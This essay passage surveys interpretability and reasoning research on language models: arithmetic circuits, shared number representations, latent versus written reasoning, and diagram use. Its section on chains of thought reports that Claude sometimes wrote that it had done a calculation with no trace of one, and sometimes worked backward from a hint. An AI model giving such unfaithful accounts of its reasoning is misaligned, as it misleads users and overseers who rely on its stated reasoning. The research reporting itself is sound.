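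The addition depends mainly on 28 of the thousands of neurons, or single units, in one layer of the network. Llama uses largely the same neurons for ordinary sums as for months, days of the week and hours. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. The neurons work with circles, but these suit decimal numbers rather than a year of 12 months. Goodfire, an interpretability company involved in the research, gives the example of 6 + 8, which comes to 0 on the circle of 2, 4 on the circle of 5 and 4 on the circle of 10. Those three positions determine only the last digit of 14, so the model needs larger circles for the rest.

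Llama doesn't seem to use its circle of months to count months. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to patterns in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and December is as close to January as June is to July. They proved that a simple system that learns only which words occur together will arrange words with this pattern in a circle, and systems of this kind trained on Wikipedia do so.

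The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and explains, for example, why systems that learn from music arrange chords in the "circle of fifths" that musicians use.

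A table of how often words occur together is enough to produce the circle of months, though the table doesn't visualise anything. So finding such a circle in a model isn't evidence that the model visualises, or even that it uses the circle. To show that it uses the circle, researchers have to change the activations and see the answer change with them. Even this shows only that the model uses a certain structure, not that it has a mental picture.

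### The same number from text and from a picture

If language models have an internal code for numbers, it should be the same however a number reaches them. Juan and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4 by presenting arithmetic problems as text and as images of the same text. For example, the model might get 52 from the text "17 + 35" or from an image of "91 − 39". For each kind of problem, they found 22 directions in the model's activations that largely controlled the answer. When they replaced the values along those directions with values from another problem, Gemma usually gave the other problem's answer.

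The directions for text did not work well for pictures, or the other way round. Using one set in place of the other had on average 53.2% of the effect of using the right set. But when Juan and colleagues rotated and rescaled one arrangement of numbers to fit the other, this rose to 91.4%. The two arrangements were like two maps of the same town, drawn at different scales and with north pointing in different directions. (It's the arrangement inside the activations that they rotated, not the picture of the sum.)

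This suggests that Gemma represents numbers in a way that is specific to neither text nor images. The pictures contained only typed sums, though, so the experiment tested whether Gemma can read numbers in an image, not whether it understands a diagram. The results also cast doubt on how widely the helix applies, because the most circle-like directions accounted for only 23% of the effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

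Anthropic found something similar when researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to a feature for largeness, which Claude then expressed in the language of the question. Anthropic describes this as a sign of a universal "language of thought". But Fodor's inner code also combines concepts by rules, and shared features alone don't show that Claude does this.

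Gemma also provides a small example of serialisation. It has to write 52 one digit at a time, but Juan and colleagues found that its activations already contain information about the whole number when it writes the 5. They took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped a part of the activations that has little effect on the digit being written. The first digit stayed the same, but the second changed to match the other number in 77.6% of cases.

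### Is the chain of thought the reasoning?

A chain of thought might be a longer version of the same thing, in which the model works out an argument in its activations and then writes it down. But each step the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the writing could be part of the reasoning, as Feynman said of his notes.

Claude's written reasoning seems to match its internal computation only some of the time. When Anthropic gave it a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the chain of thought was consistent with the activations, which included an intermediate step for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. All of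 these chains of thought could look equally convincing to a reader.

Recent models also solve more problems without any visible reasoning. To find out how much writing contributes, researchers have trained models to replace their written steps with activations. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) calls this latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps are lists of numbers that the model doesn't put into words, rather than tokens. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that choosing a token commits the model to a single path, which allows precise calculation but can hurt the result if an early step is wrong.

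The best-known early method is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They cited brain studies, including those of Amalric and Dehaene, as a reason to think words might not be the best medium for reasoning. A language model normally turns its final activations into a token, which becomes part of its next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the activations themselves as the next input.

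Coconut did worse than written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but better on ProsQA, a logic test that Hao and colleagues designed. In ProsQA, a model reads statements about invented categories, such as "every lempus is a rorpus", and has to work out which category an individual belongs to. It has to find a chain of statements that leads to the right category and avoid the dead ends. Coconut got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its steps.

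Hao and colleagues thought Coconut did better because it could consider several chains at once. In one example, the model gave its top category a probability of 33% after the first unwritten step. After the second, it switched to a different branch and gave a category on that branch 87%. A model that had written down its first choice might not have been able to switch.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this explanation, which was appealing because it resembled what Hadamard said about keeping a whole argument in view. The researchers replaced the unwritten steps with placeholders that passed nothing from one step to the next. The model couldn't have been searching in this way, yet they found the same apparent search in it. It scored 95.4% on ProsQA, compared with 98.0% for their version of Coconut. When they removed Coconut's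 unwritten steps altogether, it still scored 97.8%.

Removing the unwritten steps cut Coconut's score on school arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%, so they clearly mattered for that task. Aswal and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat such steps as hidden computation, not hidden explanations. As with the circle of months, a pattern that looks like reasoning may play no part in how the model reaches its answer.

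Early latent reasoning methods like Coconut worked best in small models. As models grew, written reasoning improved faster, and the gap between the two widened. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, nearly closed it at three billion parameters with a method called LOTUS. LOTUS puts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer and runs the model over all of them repeatedly, so each pass can refine the last. The model then writes only the answer.

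The results on GSM8K show how much the unwritten steps contribute. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and SIM-CoT is a method that came after Coconut and before LOTUS.

| Method | Model | No reasoning | Unwritten steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | GPT-2 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| LOTUS | GPT-2 | 19.1% | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| SIM-CoT | Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| LOTUS | Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 70.0% | 71.5% |

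LOTUS also took less than half as long to reason as the model that wrote out its steps. When the written steps were full sentences rather than short formulas, LOTUS was almost seven times as fast and about equally accurate, at 68.1% compared with 68.4%. Most of the words in those solutions therefore seem unnecessary for reaching the answer, though a reader might want them.

LOTUS scored 70.0% when trained to make six passes, but only 14.6% when trained to make two. A model evidently needs several rounds of computation for these problems, but it doesn't have to write something down after each one.

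LOTUS learned its steps from text, though they may sound like Hadamard's wordless thought. During training, Fan and colleagues compared each blank position with a token from a written solution. When they translated the positions back into tokens after training, the most likely token matched the written solution 70.9% of the time. The model also gave some probability to correct steps from other solutions, so it wasn't just storing one line of text.

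Coconut also needed written solutions. Hao and colleagues began with these and gradually replaced the written steps with unwritten ones. When they skipped this stage, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than a model with no reasoning steps. Number words may play a similar role for children learning exact numbers.

These experiments used small models and problems that rarely take more than six steps. A proof in a research paper can have thousands, and its author has to be able to go back and check them. Nothing in the results suggests that a model could carry out and check that many steps in its activations. Written steps would still be useful as memory even if the important ideas came from somewhere else.

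### Reading a diagram

Many leading models also accept images. Software typically cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with the lists for the words. A model can therefore receive a geometry problem with its diagram, but it may not use the diagram.

Renrui Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with *MathVerse*, a set of 2,612 problems with diagrams. They prepared six versions of each problem, varying how much information was in the text and how much was in the picture. In one version, the text repeats what the diagram shows. Another keeps that text but removes the diagram, and a third puts the whole question inside the image. Most of the models relied heavily on the text, and some scored over five percentage points higher without the diagram.

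Larkin and Simon would have expected the opposite from people. For some of these models, the diagram was just one more thing to misread.

A simpler test suggests that misreading was a large part of the problem. In *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024), Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models questions that require almost no reasoning, such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The models averaged about 58% accuracy, and the best got about 78%. They couldn't reliably tell from an accurate figure whether two circles overlap, which is a co-exact fact that Euclid could safely read from even a rough one.

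The researchers also found that the part of a model that processes images often had enough information to answer correctly, but the rest of the model failed to turn that information into a correct answer. So "misreading" covers at least two faults, and a sharper image would fix neither. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current ones can see. The method is still useful because you can't tell from a wrong answer to a geometry problem whether the model misread the figure or reasoned badly about it.

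### Drawing while solving

People often add to a diagram as they work, for instance by drawing an extra line in a triangle. Yushi Hu and colleagues (2024) let language models do this in *Visual Sketchpad*. The model writes a short program that draws on the figure, then receives the new image and continues. This improved scores by an average of 12.7% on mathematical tasks, which included geometry, graphs of functions and problems about networks.

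The improvement may not have come from seeing the drawings. To plot a function, the program first has to calculate its values, and those calculations might help even if the model didn't see the curve. AlphaGeometry added points to figures as strings of symbols, without using images.

The MIRA benchmark tests whether pictures help models reason, without requiring the models to draw them. In *When Visualizing Is the First Step to Reasoning* (2025), Yiyang Zhou and colleagues collected 546 problems that are hard to solve without a sketch, including some about geometry, physical motion and spatial puzzles, and prepared useful intermediate pictures for them. Models did poorly when given only the original problem, even if they could reason in writing. With the pictures, their scores rose by an average of 33.7% in relative terms (for example, a rise from 15% to about 20%). Written guidance designed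 to match the pictures helped much less.

This is fairly good evidence that pictures can help models with problems that require keeping track of where things are. It doesn't show that the models could have produced the pictures, and the problems were chosen because pictures help. There is little reason to expect the same benefit for a sum like 36 + 59 or an identity in algebra. The models also got many of the problems wrong even with the pictures, so a lack of pictures can't have been their only difficulty.

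Models can learn to make their own drawings. For *MathCanvas* (2025), Weikang Shi and colleagues trained a model on 15.2 million examples of creating and editing diagrams, then on 219,000 worked solutions that mix text with drawings, to teach it when to draw as well as how. On the project's own benchmark of about 3,000 problems, it scored 86% higher in relative terms than strong comparison models. But the model had been trained on solutions in the same style, and we can't tell from the overall figure how much of the improvement came from the drawings and how much from the extra mathematics.

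In *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025), Zeyuan Yang and colleagues trained a model to insert lists of numbers between its words instead of producing a visible drawing. The training first pushed these lists to match a compressed version of a helpful image, then dropped that requirement and let the model adapt them to the task. The model did better on spatial problems, such as planning a route through a grid, than versions that reasoned only in text.

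This is the closest any of these systems comes to a mental image, since the lists begin as substitutes for real pictures. But they may not stay picture-like once the model can adapt them freely. To find out whether they do, someone would have to change, for example, the part of a list that stands for a wall in the grid and see whether the model then plans a route around it.
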